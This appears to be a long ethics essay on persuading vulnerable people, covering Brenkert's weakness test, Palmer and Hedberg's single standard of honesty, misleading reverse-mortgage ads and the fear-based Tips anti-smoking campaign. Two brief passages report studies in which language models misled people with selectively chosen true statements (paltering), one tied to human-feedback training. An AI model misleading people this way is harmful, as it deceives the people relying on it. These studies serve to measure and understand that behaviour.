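Brenkert's classification does not separate vulnerabilities that create needs from those that reduce capacity. Allergies and poverty mainly create needs. A man with a nut allergy, for example, can read a label as well as anyone. Senility and immaturity reduce capacity. Grief and serious illness often do both, and so can poverty when it makes people desperate. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* finds that writers on medical ethics also combine the two ideas, associating vulnerability with a risk of harm and exploitation, and with a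 limited capacity for autonomy. It adds that these writers have trouble reconciling the duty to protect vulnerable people with the duty to respect their choices.

Mistaking a need for a weakness can be insulting. If a benefits office assumes that poor claimants cannot handle a choice, it may leave out options they would have wanted. Sarah Skwire makes a similar complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, a book by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She suggests that they call some sales practices manipulative because they themselves think the buyers' choices are irrational.

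Limiting the view to reduced capacity also leaves out people who have sound judgement but urgent needs. Suppose the borrower sees the £600 total in large type, understands it and signs because she needs her car. She would also sign with her judgement fully restored, so the letter passes the test. The garage that overcharges the stranded motorist passes too. If these deals are exploitative, it is because of their terms, which the test does not examine. A defender of the weakness view could extend it to urgent needs, but would then have to explain why selling a panic button at a normal price is acceptable. The obvious explanation is that the price is fair, but that explanation relies on the interests view.

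### When capacity cannot be restored

In step 3 we imagine people without their weakness, but sometimes the weakness can't be separated from the need. A widower choosing a coffin might pick the cheapest one if he weren't grieving, but only because he would no longer care. His wish to do right by his wife is not a defect in his judgement, though the grief behind it may also stop him from comparing prices. Craving raises the same problem. A smoker with no craving would ignore the low-tar advertisement, but he would also turn down free nicotine patches, so both the cigarette company's offer and the quitline's would fail the test.

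The test needs adjusting for such people. For the smoker, we can leave the craving in place and ask what he would choose to do about it when he is calm. For the widower, we might imagine what his wife's sister would choose, since she is also in mourning but has slept and has arranged a funeral before. Both adjustments seem reasonable, but they require us to decide which of a person's feelings express what he values and which get in his way. Two honest people could decide differently, and a funeral director has a financial reason to count the desire for an expensive coffin as love.

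This kind of adjustment doesn't work for a woman with severe dementia, because with her capacity restored she might be living at home, still driving and wanting quite different things. A seven-year-old with an adult's judgement is even harder to imagine. Brenkert answers that young children, severely mentally ill people and old people who are no longer competent cannot be customers at all. A firm could then address whoever makes decisions for them. But care home staff still have to talk to the woman about her medicine, and they can only ask whether someone who knows her well and wishes her well would approve of how they do it. That person would have to judge by her interests, so for people with the least capacity the weakness view becomes a version of the interests view.

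### Messages that succeed in both ways

Most messages succeed partly because recipients understand them and partly because of recipients' weaknesses. Suppose a health service invites people to a cancer screening, and 10% of those who fully understand the letter attend, compared with 14% of the rest, some of whom think attendance is compulsory. Misunderstanding accounts for four of the second group's 14 percentage points, or 29%. The share is 75% for the loan letter and 80% for the low-tar advertisement. The screening letter is clearly better than those two, but no percentage marks the point at which a sender starts relying on a weakness.

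It may be more useful to look at what the sender does about the gap. The health service could add a sentence saying that people are free to decline. If it knows about the confusion and leaves the sentence out to keep attendance up, it is relying on the weakness, even though the share is small and the screening may do people good.

Response rates are also weak evidence of why any one person responded. A smoker may call a quitline partly because of the statistics and partly out of panic, and he may not know which of them made him call.

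Susser and colleagues think that a person can be manipulated even if he would have made the same choice anyway, which raises a further difficulty for the test. A message passes if it gets a 10% response both from readers who see through it and from readers who do not, even though it may have fooled everyone in the second group. The nurse has also lied to the patients who would have given up smoking whatever she told them.

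## The view that one standard of honesty is enough for everyone

The nurse told a smoker that his clear scan showed damage. A simpler explanation of why this was wrong is that she lied, and lying to a calm patient would have been just as wrong. Palmer and Hedberg think this kind of explanation covers every case. They hold that deception, manipulation, coercion and price gouging are wrong whoever the target is. Vulnerable people run a greater risk of these wrongs and may suffer more from them, but no separate wrong applies only to them. Similarly, an old man with a weak lock is more likely to be burgled than his neighbours, but burgling him is the same crime as burgling them.

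On this view, marketers owe everyone the same things. They must describe the product accurately, include the relevant information and not try to deceive anyone. Palmer and Hedberg would rather regulators got better at spotting deception and manipulation than wrote separate rules for vulnerable people. Palmer and Hedberg still expect marketers to take more care with some audiences, because a sales pitch that most adults would see through may deceive someone who is confused. A marketer who ignores that possibility is reckless or negligent.

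### Palmer and Hedberg's answers to Brenkert

Palmer and Hedberg find four possible arguments in Brenkert's article for his view that selling to people through their weaknesses is unfair, and reject all four.

One objection to this view is that it is unfair to take advantage of something a person cannot control. Palmer and Hedberg reply with the example of a boxer who knows that his opponent has a weak chin. The opponent was born with it, but they argue that aiming at it is fair. They anticipate the objection that boxers agree to have their weaknesses attacked and shoppers do not, so they add the example of a shop owner who sells clothes for big and tall customers and aims her advertising at tall people. Her customers did not choose their height either, but advertising to them is not unfair.

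Another argument comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as a means to our own ends. The shop owner uses her customers to make a profit, but she is not *merely* using them, because she gives them honest advice about what fits and doesn't pressure them to buy. Someone might object that tall people are not specially vulnerable, so Palmer and Hedberg also use their example of a marketer who promotes healthy food to children purely for the children's benefit.

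Brenkert might also argue that it is unfair to profit from a weak bargaining position that someone could not avoid. Tall people have few places to buy clothes, so a shop for them can charge more than an ordinary one, and with fewer customers it may have to. Palmer and Hedberg see nothing wrong with that. They agree that we could accuse the owner of exploitation if she found that she had the only such shop within 100 miles and started charging $300 for a T-shirt. But they would call this price gouging, which is wrong whatever the customer's size.

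The hardest objection to a single standard to answer is that some people are much less able than others to protect their own interests. Palmer and Hedberg reply that if these people are easier to sway, they are only in more danger from practices that are already wrong. If they are not competent to take part in a market at all, nobody may market to them, however honestly. Palmer and Hedberg accept this for people who cannot choose rationally. But Brenkert's category of cognitive vulnerability also includes people who lack education or sophistication as shoppers. These people can make their own purchases, even if they miss the best bargains.

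### Brenkert's best replies

A defender of Brenkert can say that most of these examples involve the wrong kind of vulnerability, since being tall does not affect a man's judgement. Palmer and Hedberg say that it does not matter whether tall people are specially vulnerable, because they need the shop example only to disprove a general claim about taking advantage of what people cannot control. Their logic is right, but Brenkert could replace that claim with a narrower one, that it is unfair to sell to people through a weakness *in their judgement* that they cannot control. Neither the boxer example nor the shop example counts against the narrower claim.

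The same reply applies to the panic button, because a frail woman can want one without being confused. It also applies to life insurance, which Palmer and Hedberg think nobody could market effectively without targeting people who are more likely to die. They themselves compare selling the button to telling an athlete how a sports drink helps the body recover, and the athlete's thirst is not a flaw in his reasoning.

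The healthy-food campaign is a better counterexample because it involves weak judgement. But it shows only that someone can rely on a weakness without treating people merely as a means, provided she acts solely for their good. If the marketer used the same cartoon rabbit to sell sugary cereal, she could not use that defence. Palmer and Hedberg would then have to show that the cereal advertisement was deceptive or manipulative.

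They could probably do so, but only by coming close to Brenkert's position. They do not define manipulation, but they mention as helpful a framework that counts a tactic as manipulative if it is meant to work by deception or by playing on a vulnerability in the audience's normal decision-making. *Manipulation*, a thesis chapter on online advertising, also ties manipulation to vulnerabilities in how people decide. If this is right, a general rule against manipulation already forbids most of what Brenkert wants to forbid.

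The remaining dispute is whether vulnerable people need a rule of their own, and Palmer and Hedberg have the better argument. The blanket firm telephones people with dementia in the evening, and it would be doing the same thing if it rang healthy adults at three in the morning to catch them half asleep. A rule against seeking people out when they cannot think clearly would protect both groups. Holmen (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about online advertising in *Is it getting too personal?*, arguing that personalised and generic advertisements are morally on a par in their potential to undermine consumers' autonomy.

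This argument requires a broad definition of "honesty." Selling a $300 T-shirt with a clear price tag is not dishonest, so Palmer and Hedberg need some idea of a fair price to explain what is wrong with it, which the interests view tries to provide. They also need an account of relying on a weakness to explain what is wrong with the blanket calls. Under their view, everyone is entitled to the same protection, but exactly what that protection is remains unclear.

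### Whether mentioning a risk trades on fear

Palmer and Hedberg answer the reply about the panic button. Brenkert might let a seller of panic buttons mention an old woman's frailty as long as he did not try to confuse or frighten her. Palmer and Hedberg wonder whether anyone could tell her about the danger of falling without making her afraid, and so using her fear to make a sale. Advertising to her family would not help, because a slogan such as "What if your elderly mother falls down the stairs when she's alone?" uses the family's fear instead.

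They are probably right that any honest sales pitch for a panic button will make its audience at least a little uneasy. But fear is not always a weakness. Suppose that 30 in every 100 women of the customer's age fall each year, and that one of those 30 lies on the floor for hours before help comes. If she hears these figures, worries a little and buys the button, her fear has drawn her attention to a real danger. The pitch doesn't violate Noggle's standard that emotions should fit the situation.

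The seller relies on a weakness if the sale depends on the buyer feeling more fear than the risk warrants. He might give the same figures and then spend ten minutes describing a neighbour who lay dying in her hallway for two days. That looks like manipulation, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether some such tactics are manipulative may depend on further details.

The rejoinder still has some force, since nobody can say exactly how much fear a one-in-a-hundred risk deserves. This is a reason to be unsure about borderline pitches, but it does not show that the pitch with the figures and the pitch with the dying neighbour are alike. The slogan about the mother is harder to judge because it is a question. It makes no claim that could be inaccurate, but it could still convince a daughter that a fall is far more likely than it is.

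### True messages that can still mislead or exploit

Accuracy seems to be the easiest part of honesty to check, because a sender can compare each sentence with the facts, but a message can be accurate and still seem wrong.

A message may be true but reach someone during a crisis. In 1989, lawyers in Florida were sending people 700,000 letters a year offering their services, and 40% of the letters went to accident victims or their survivors. One person complained that a lawyer had written to his mother three days after his father's funeral. The Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, banned such letters for 30 days after an accident. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the ban by five votes to four, although nobody had shown that the letters were misleading.

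The ruling does not establish that the lawyers took advantage of grief. The Bar had argued earlier in the case that it was protecting people from undue influence, but it dropped that argument, and the U.S. Supreme Court relied on privacy and the profession's reputation. In a survey of people who had received lawyers' letters, 45% thought the letters were designed to take advantage of "gullible or unstable people". But that is an opinion about the lawyers' purpose, not evidence that anyone hired the wrong lawyer. Some of the letters may have been useful. If an insurer offers a widow a low settlement in the first week, she would benefit from hearing from a lawyer before she signs.

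Reading a letter is not enough to determine whether its timing is manipulative. It would help to know whether the widow would have hired the same lawyer a month later. The ban covers everyone who has had an accident, including people who were barely hurt, so at least no one has to guess who is too upset to decide.

A message can also mislead by what it leaves out. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983) counts an omission as misleading when the missing information is needed to stop a claim or a reasonable expectation from misleading people. No advertisement can include everything, and the FTC does not require sellers to add every fact that would be useful.

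Omissions that only an expert would notice are especially harmful to ordinary readers. A reverse mortgage, for example, lets older homeowners borrow against their home and repay the loan when they sell it, move out or die. A lender might truthfully advertise that there are no monthly payments. An accountant would see at once that unpaid interest must be accumulating. At 6% a year, a $100,000 loan grows to about $179,000 in ten years and $321,000 in twenty. A retired bus driver may notice only that he will have one fewer bill, and he can't ask about the interest if it doesn't occur to him that anything is missing.

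Finally, words can be literally true but easy to misread. In 2015 an American regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), studied 97 advertisements for reverse mortgages and interviewed about 60 homeowners aged 62 and over. Some did not realise a reverse mortgage was a loan. Others thought the money was already theirs, because it came from the value of their home, and that they would never have to repay it.

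Many of the advertisements called the money "tax free". Ambrose (2015), in *CFPB*, an article for the older people's organisation AARP, reports that participants thought this meant borrowers no longer paid property tax. Stacy Canan explains in advice to consumers that it means only that borrowers owe no income tax on the money, which is generally true of any loan. The mistake is dangerous because borrowers who stop paying property tax can lose their homes.

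The CFPB did not compare these homeowners with younger ones, so its study cannot show that age made them misread the advertisements. If forty-year-olds misunderstand "tax free" just as often, the advertisements are misleading regardless of age, as Palmer and Hedberg would expect.

A rule against false statements prevents much of the harm. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers had a language model argue for conspiracy theories but told it to use only true statements. This reduced its power to increase belief by about two thirds, perhaps partly because the model went along with the task less often. But it still increased belief by 8%, apparently by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which writers on deception call paltering.

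### Judging accuracy by the text or by its readers' beliefs

When a lender uses the words "tax free" to older homeowners who will think of property tax, the words are accurate if accuracy depends only on the text, but not if it depends on what the audience will come to believe. Judging the text is more predictable for senders, who control what they write but not how people read it. But the purpose of accurate messages is to give people accurate beliefs. Palmer and Hedberg seem committed to judging by beliefs, since they accept that a practice which is harmless in general may deceive vulnerable people.

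The FTC applies a single standard but takes the audience into account. It asks whether a message is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that could affect their decision. If the seller is addressing a particular group, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. It would judge an advertisement that offers terminally ill people a cure by its effect on an ordinary terminally ill person, and one that promotes a prescription drug to doctors by what doctors know.

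The FTC also considers the overall impression that a message leaves. Accurate small print may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. Under this approach, the lender offering £300 could not defend its letter just by pointing to the total in small grey type.

There has to be some limit to a writer's responsibility for misreadings, or nobody could write anything. The FTC quotes a 1963 decision on "Danish pastry". A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker elsewhere may still use the name. An advertiser is not responsible for every strange idea that an unrepresentative few may form.

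This limit could leave out the people who most need protection, since the same decision dismisses the misunderstandings of "the foolish or feeble-minded". The FTC partly deals with the problem in its statement by presuming that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it. A firm that wants confused people to misread its letter therefore cannot defend itself by saying that only confused people did. But a firm that misleads them through carelessness might escape liability. Suppose a leaflet goes to a million homes and 2% of readers misunderstand it because they have dementia. If one more sentence would correct the misunderstanding for those 20,000 people, it is hard to see why the firm should leave it out.

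A sender can find out what its audience will believe by showing the message to some of them and asking. It should ask about particular facts, such as whether a borrower still has to pay property tax, rather than whether they liked the message or found it clear, because people can approve of text that misleads them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that training language models on human feedback was associated with more frequent and more harmful paltering (misleading people with true statements).

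Asking experts to look for misleading sentences is less reliable. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports on conversations in which people or language models tried to persuade others to choose particular answers, often wrong ones. The judges who labelled the conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other feature. Only 51 of the 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so checking for falsehoods would have caught nearly all the misleading conversations. But these persuaders were free to lie, and the conspiracy experiment suggests that a ban on lies pushes some persuaders towards paltering.

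The one-standard view is much stronger if accuracy is judged by what the audience comes to believe, because this explains how the same words can be honest to one audience and dishonest to another. But a person can believe nothing false and still need protection. A debtor who gives in on the fifth phone call knows he cannot afford the payment, so only a rule against pressure would help him.

### The complaint that protection is patronising

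Another reason to prefer a single standard is that a separate one requires deciding who is vulnerable. Marketers often defend themselves by saying that protecting certain audiences merely patronises them. Wolburg (2005), in *Drawing the line between targeting and patronizing*, takes this worry seriously but does not treat it as a general excuse. Wolburg distinguishes vulnerable people from those who are only disadvantaged, to help decide when some protection is needed.

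Labelling a group as vulnerable can offend its members. In the early 1990s, the Heileman Brewing Company planned to market a malt liquor called PowerMaster to Black people in inner cities, but dropped the plan after widespread opposition. *Marketing to Inner-City Blacks* (Brenkert, 1998) examines the moral objections, including the charge that the company took unfair advantage. A Black teacher living in one of those neighbourhoods might well have opposed the campaign because of the harm drinking was doing there, but he could also have resented any suggestion that he was worse than a white teacher at judging a beer advertisement.

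Labels for groups can also be inaccurate. The American Marketing Association's *The Myth Around Financial Vulnerability* (2023) reports that most consumers, not only those on low incomes, may be financially vulnerable at some point, for example after a divorce or on retirement. A rule that protected only poor borrowers would cover a careful woman who has lived on a small pension for years but miss a well-paid man in the month after his divorce. *Navigating the Central Tensions in Research on At-Risk Consumers* describes a similar tension for researchers between focusing on people's vulnerabilities and focusing on their strengths.

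The complaint is stronger against labelling people as vulnerable than against writing carefully for them. It also suits companies that profit from confusion. A lender that prints the total cost in large type for every borrower insults nobody and does not need to work out which of them read with difficulty. But if it sends everyone a letter written only for confident readers, it treats its customers equally only in sending them the same letter.

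## Whether quit-smoking campaigns may use fear and shame

Frightening advertisements about smoking upset smokers who try to quit and fail. This makes them harder to defend than printing the cost of a loan in large type, which helps some borrowers and harms none. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Efforts to help smokers quit stall under Trump* (2026) describes several such advertisements that ran on American television. One shows a man with a hole in his throat where his larynx used to be. In another, a woman who has lost her larynx says in a robotic voice that she wishes she had never seen a cigarette, and viewers then read that she died two days later.

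These advertisements come from *Tips From Former Smokers*, a campaign that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran from 2012 to 2025. Real people tell their own stories, and each advertisement gives details of free help, so the campaign seems honest and seems to serve its audience's interests. The objection is that it uses fear to influence people who already find it hard to act on their own decisions.

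### Why smokers are vulnerable and how campaigns respond

When the Tips campaign began, about half of American smokers tried to quit each year, but the annual rate of lasting success was only 5%, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Nearly all of these people probably already knew that smoking is dangerous. They struggled to keep to a decision made calmly when a craving came later. Addiction therefore creates a special need for help with quitting and reduces a smoker's capacity to resist cigarettes and advertisements for them.

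A campaign can prepare smokers to outlast the cravings that return after they quit. CBS News' *The quit‑smoking ads that helped millions are ending* (2025) describes Leslie Allison-Seei, who had smoked for over forty years when she started coughing up blood. Her doctor gave her nicotine patches and the number of a quitline. Thirty days after she quit, she had a fight with her husband and smoked again. Without scolding her, her quitline coach told her to start again and to keep cigarettes out of the house, so that getting one would take five minutes, long enough for most urges to pass.

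Campaigns can also prepare people for relapse. The Los Angeles menthol campaign drew on a theory that sorts people by how ready they are to change, and Humphrey and colleagues say its 2023 advertisements encouraged smokers to celebrate each attempt to quit. Without such encouragement, someone on a fifth attempt may take the first four as proof that they can't quit.

Some groups need less persuading to quit than campaign planners might expect. Murphy-Hoefer, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Association Between the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign and Smoking Cessation*, found that the odds of having recently tried to quit were 55% higher for Black smokers and 90% higher for Hispanic smokers than for white smokers, after adjusting for differences such as income and education. A coach or free patches may help these smokers more than additional fear would.

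Campaigns can also give smokers a reason to quit without frightening them, by correcting a belief that keeps people smoking. Many smokers think cigarettes are good for their mental health, but reviews have linked quitting to less anxiety and depression. Fincham-Campbell, Brose and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived impact of mass media campaign messages on smoking and mental health*, point out that campaigns rarely mention this link. They developed two short draft videos about it and surveyed 1,504 people on the videos' likely impact.

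### What Tips achieved

The first wave of Tips ran for three months from March 2012, with $54 million in funding. McAfee, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Effect of the first federally funded US antismoking national media campaign*, surveyed 3,051 smokers before and after it. Of these, 78% remembered seeing at least one of the advertisements on television. The share who had recently tried to quit rose from 31.1% to 34.8%, and 13.4% of those who tried were not smoking at the follow-up. Applied to the whole country, these figures suggest that 1.64 million more smokers tried to quit and 220,000 of them succeeded, at least temporarily.

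This was a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that spring could explain part of the rise. The follow-up also came too early to show who had quit for good. Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues later estimated that the 2012 wave led to about 104,000 lasting quits, less than half the earlier figure.

Their own study is stronger because it compares places as well as dates. They used 35,275 survey responses from 9,653 smokers between 2012 and 2018, and matched each response to the amount of Tips television advertising in the smoker's area over the previous three months. Smokers were more likely to have tried to quit where and when more advertising had aired. A typical amount of advertising raised the share trying to quit in a given quarter by 3.9 percentage points.

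Over the seven years, this comes to about 16.4 million extra attempts to quit, made by fewer people because one smoker can try several times. About seven in every 100 of these attempts lasted six months, and about six in 100 remained after the researchers allowed for later relapse, which gives an estimate of just over a million lasting quits. This estimate is less certain than the estimate of attempts because the researchers could measure six-month quitting in only four of the seven years and took the later relapse rate from other studies.

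The researchers worked for the CDC, which ran the campaign, and for RTI International, a research institute that evaluated it, which is a reason to look for other evidence. Davis, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence of the Impact of the Tips From Former Smokers Campaign*, found the same link with quit attempts in a separate national survey, although the team was much the same. RTI International's *A National Tobacco Cessation Campaign’s Role in Reducing Preventable Death* says that the evaluation also included experiments that varied the amount of advertising across television markets. Such experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than a survey alone.

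In the newest evaluation, *The long-term impact of the Tips From Former Smokers® Campaign*, Mann, Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues (2025) compared weekly calls to the national quitline with the amount of advertising in each area. They estimated that the campaign produced nearly 2.1 million extra calls between 2012 and 2023.

Tips went off the air around September 2025, after the government laid off the staff of the CDC's smoking office. Quit for Life, which runs quitlines in 19 states, received 25% fewer calls in the first half of 2026 than in the first half of 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports falls of about 45% in Texas and 25% in California. Losing the advertisements may not be the only cause, because the CDC had also withheld money from the states' own anti-smoking programmes. Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, reports that smoking itself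 kept falling, to a record low of 9% of American adults in 2025, and credits decades of taxes, price rises and smoking bans as well as campaigns.

There is strong evidence that Tips got people to try quitting. But its advertisements always combined a frightening story with an offer of help, so the evaluations cannot show how much the fear contributed.

### When fear helps

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples from experiments, with about 27,000 participants in all. Within each sample, it compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none.

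The overall effect was *d* = 0.29, meaning that the average result among people who saw the frightening message was 0.29 standard deviations better than the comparison group's. If results follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the message did better than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect is modest but could matter in a campaign that reaches millions of people.

| Type of frightening message | Effect (*d*) | Samples |
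|---|---|---|
| About smoking | 0.26 | 40 |
| Says that the advice works or that people can follow it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Says neither | 0.21 | 154 |
| Recommends doing something once | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |

Quitting smoking takes daily effort, but calling a quitline takes one decision. The last two rows may therefore be a reason to end a frightening advertisement with a quitline number and leave help with the daily effort to a coach.

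The type of reassurance may matter too. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) distinguished between telling people that the recommended action works and telling them that they can do it. Across 158 comparisons of intentions and behaviour, they found an overall effect of 0.31. Frightening messages had more effect when they included reassurance that the action works, but telling people they could do it made no clear difference. For smokers, this suggests that "nicotine patches and coaching improve your chances" is a better line than "you can do it". However, only one of the studies they found had varied reassurance about ability separately, so they may have missed a real benefit.

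More fear does not necessarily make a message more effective. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate fear in 21 samples and found a difference in effect of −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24. Campaigns that choose the most horrifying picture available may therefore upset people for no extra benefit.

Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which fear clearly backfired. The worst result came from 18 samples in which the message mentioned death and asked people to give up something that mattered to their self-esteem, as smoking may for very committed smokers. The estimated effect was −0.11, but the margin of error includes zero, so the result could be due to chance. It is still a reason for caution, because committed smokers are among the people campaigners most want to reach.

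These averages probably overstate somewhat how well fear gets people to stop smoking. More than half of the samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis were university students, and many studies measured attitudes or intentions, which are easier to change than a long-standing habit. Bigsby and Albarracín mention an earlier meta-analysis of behaviour alone, which found a small, statistically non-significant effect of 0.11 across eight comparisons. Specialists still disagree. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that the CDC favours frightening messages, whereas the Drug Free Action Alliance, a prevention group, considers them ineffective.

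Hawkins and colleagues found that the evidence for tailoring messages is also mixed. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* re-examined 30 meta-analyses of choices such as whether to adapt a message to its audience's culture and whether to stress that the advice works. It concludes that these choices usually matter little, and that they don't reliably help even under the conditions that are supposed to favour them. A campaign should therefore test each advertisement on smokers, even when the advertisement follows the usual advice.

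### Avoidance, distress and shame

A message that works on average can still be bad for some viewers. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes 1953 research in which Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to messages that cause anxiety. People may stop paying attention, become hostile to whoever is giving the message, or play down the danger. A smoker might leave the room during the advertisement, complain about government nagging, or remind himself that his grandfather smoked until he was ninety. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found that fear encourages both defensive and healthy reactions, and that behaviour changes most when a message combines strong fear with strong reassurance that people can do something about the danger.

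*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) found that people who were angrier about a message were less persuaded by it (r = −0.23), though some may have been angry because they already disagreed. The same analysis found that describing what people stand to lose made them no angrier than describing what they stand to gain. This suggests that campaigns can talk about the harm of smoking without angering people, as long as they don't lecture them.

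Smokers see the pictures on cigarette packs many times a day, which makes them a useful test of whether distress helps people quit. In an Austrian survey, *Responses to textual and pictorial cigarette pack health warnings*, 84% of smokers said that new packs with pictures had not changed how they felt, while 16% now felt bad or very bad when smoking. Regular smokers were about half as likely as occasional smokers to feel this way. Of 40 people who had quit, 36 said that the pictures had played no part in it. People don't always know what influenced them, but this is weak support for the idea that the distress is worthwhile. *The Role of Fear and Disgust* also mentions research suggesting that advertisements become less effective when they contain a lot of both frightening and disgusting images.

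The main evaluations of Tips counted quit attempts, successful quits and calls. About 94 of every 100 extra attempts ended in relapse, but it is hard to tell from these counts how a woman who has failed to quit reacts when she sees the advertisement for the tenth time. She might feel encouraged to try again or feel doomed. Smokers with mental illness may be at particular risk of feeling doomed. The review *The Effect of Tobacco Control Mass Media Campaigns on Smoking-Related Behavior* covers eight studies of such smokers, five of them about Tips, but only one study examined a campaign with advertisements aimed at this group. Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues do cite evidence that Tips increased quit attempts among smokers with mental illness.

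Using shame needs separate evidence from using fear, because shame makes smokers think badly of themselves rather than worry about what may happen to them. Neither Tannenbaum and colleagues nor Bigsby and Albarracín measured shame, so their results do not support messages that call smokers selfish or dirty. *Are smokers scared by COVID-19 risk?* cites studies in which anti-smoking messages motivated smokers to quit by making them feel guilty. But guilt is usually about something a person has done and can stop doing. The Los Angeles slogan that urged people to quit "for the Fam" may cause some guilt, but it also gives smokers a reason to stop. An advertisement in which a child says she is embarrassed by her father would mainly humiliate him.

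A campaign can also unintentionally lead other people to shame smokers. After the 2012 wave of Tips, the share of non-smokers who had recommended quitting to someone rose from 2.6% to 5.1%. Some of this advice was surely kind and useful. But a smoker who expects another remark about the smell may hide his smoking, perhaps even from the doctor who could prescribe patches. This could happen more easily as the number of smokers falls.

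### Arguments for and against frightening smokers

The best defence of Tips is that smokers have good reason to be afraid. According to the CDC, for every person who dies because of smoking, at least 30 are living with a serious illness that it caused. The most shocking stories may exaggerate one risk, since few smokers will lose a jaw, but they don't exaggerate the overall danger. Fear may even correct a bias. The pleasure of a cigarette is immediate and cancer may be thirty years away, so a vivid story can help a smoker give the cancer the weight that, when calm, he thinks it deserves.

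On this argument, Tips passes the restored-capacity test, at least for the many smokers who already want to quit. On a calm day, such a smoker would probably choose to get help with his craving, and the advertisement encourages him to do so. The advertisement's purpose is also obvious, whereas the chatbot in the European Commission's example uses subliminal techniques to help people quit.

Critics can reply that the fear may work without informing anyone. The meta-analysis *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* found that pictures frightened people more than text did, but had no effect on how threatened people thought they were or on whether they thought they could do anything about it. If only smokers' fear changes and not their beliefs, the pictures look more like pressure than argument. But only five of the studies measured how likely people thought they were to be harmed. A smoker may also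 know the odds but not think about them when he opens a pack, and reminding him of them does not bypass his judgement.

A more serious objection is that most of the people who are frightened do not benefit. Murphy-Hoefer and colleagues' figures imply that among 1,000 smokers, a typical three months of advertising leads to about 39 extra attempts to quit and two or three lasting quits. If three quarters of those smokers see the advertisements, Tips frightens roughly 300 people for each one who quits for good. RTI International estimates that the campaign prevented 129,000 early deaths, or about one for every eight lasting quits, which means it frightens roughly 2,400 people for each death it prevents. Causing that many people a few minutes of unease seems reasonable if it saves one life. It would be less reasonable if some of them were miserable for months, so the shortage of evidence about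 distress matters.

Frightening smokers is also easier to justify when help is available. Karla Sneegas, a former official in the CDC's smoking office, told CBS News that some state quitlines were cutting their coaching from several calls to one. In 2026 the CDC offered states $40 million to show old Tips advertisements again. A state that runs the advertisements while cutting back its quitline will frighten as many smokers as before but do less to help them. Fear also seems to work about half as well without reassurance, so the state would lose part of the benefit that justified frightening people.

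### What cigarette companies did with the same knowledge

Cigarette companies and health departments have noticed many of the same things about smokers, such as their health worries and their readiness to change at New Year. The Tips campaign responds to the worry with a free quitline, whereas Philip Morris offered low-tar brands.

Quit-smoking campaigns and cigarette companies also share advertising channels. The Los Angeles health department placed its advertisements against menthol cigarettes through B Code and H Code, digital networks that help brands reach Black and Hispanic audiences. It also advertised in African American weekly newspapers and on platforms owned by Blavity, a Black-owned media company. A cigarette company would have had much the same reasons to choose these outlets.

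Quitlines and cigarette companies differ most in how they use what they know about craving. A quitline coach who knows that urges pass in about five minutes can help a smoker wait. For a company, the same fact would be a reason to have cigarettes on sale within a five-minute walk. The coach succeeds when the smoker quits and no longer needs her, but the company then loses a customer.

All three criteria count against the usual cigarette advertisement, so comparing it with Tips does not show which of them matters most. Changing one thing at a time is more helpful. Suppose a company used the woman with the robotic voice, with her permission, but replaced the quitline number with an offer of low-tar cigarettes, and stated clearly that these are still deadly and that people who switch to them are less likely to quit. This advertisement would be honest and no more frightening than the original,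 but most people would still find it appalling. The honesty criterion cannot explain that reaction. The weakness criterion can explain part of it, since anyone who accepted the offer would probably be giving in to a craving. But the interests criterion explains it more simply, because the original advertisement helps smokers live longer, while the new one would help kill them. It also explains why people tolerate a health department's use of fear.

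The interests criterion is less helpful for choosing between two campaigns that are both meant to get smokers to quit. If a humiliating advertisement and a respectful one led the same number of smokers to quit for good, the main objection to the humiliating one would be that it worked by making people despise themselves. And if the CDC had hired a healthy actress to play the dying woman, just as many smokers might have called the quitline, but the CDC would have deceived them, like the nurse who lied about the scan.

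## Whether plain language and debt messages help people judge for themselves

Plain language might help people decide for themselves, or it might only make them feel able to. Some psychologists have found that people who read an easy text trust their own judgement more and feel less need to ask an expert. Making a message easier to read seems safer than making it frightening, because it doesn't upset readers, but a dishonest lender can write plainly too.

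### What plain-language editing changes

Plain-language editors choose familiar words, split long sentences and make clear who has to do what. Here is an invented letter from a lender to a customer who has missed two payments:

> Failure to remit arrears of £180 by 14 June may result in termination of the agreement and the commencement of proceedings for recovery of the full balance of £1,400, without prejudice to any request for forbearance.

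An editor could rewrite it like this:

> You have missed two payments, which add up to £180. Please pay by 14 June. If you can't, call us before then and ask for smaller payments. If you do neither, we may end your agreement and go to court for the full £1,400.

The customer no longer has to know that "forbearance" can mean smaller payments. A second editor might go further:

> You are £180 behind. Pay by 14 June and put this behind you.

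This is the easiest version to read, but it leaves out the smaller payments and the court case. A customer who has only this version might borrow the £180 at a high rate to meet the deadline, not knowing she could have asked for more time. The second editor, unlike the first, changed what the customer knows as well as the wording.

Readability formulas cannot distinguish between these two kinds of editing. They typically rely on surface features such as sentence and word length, as Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*.

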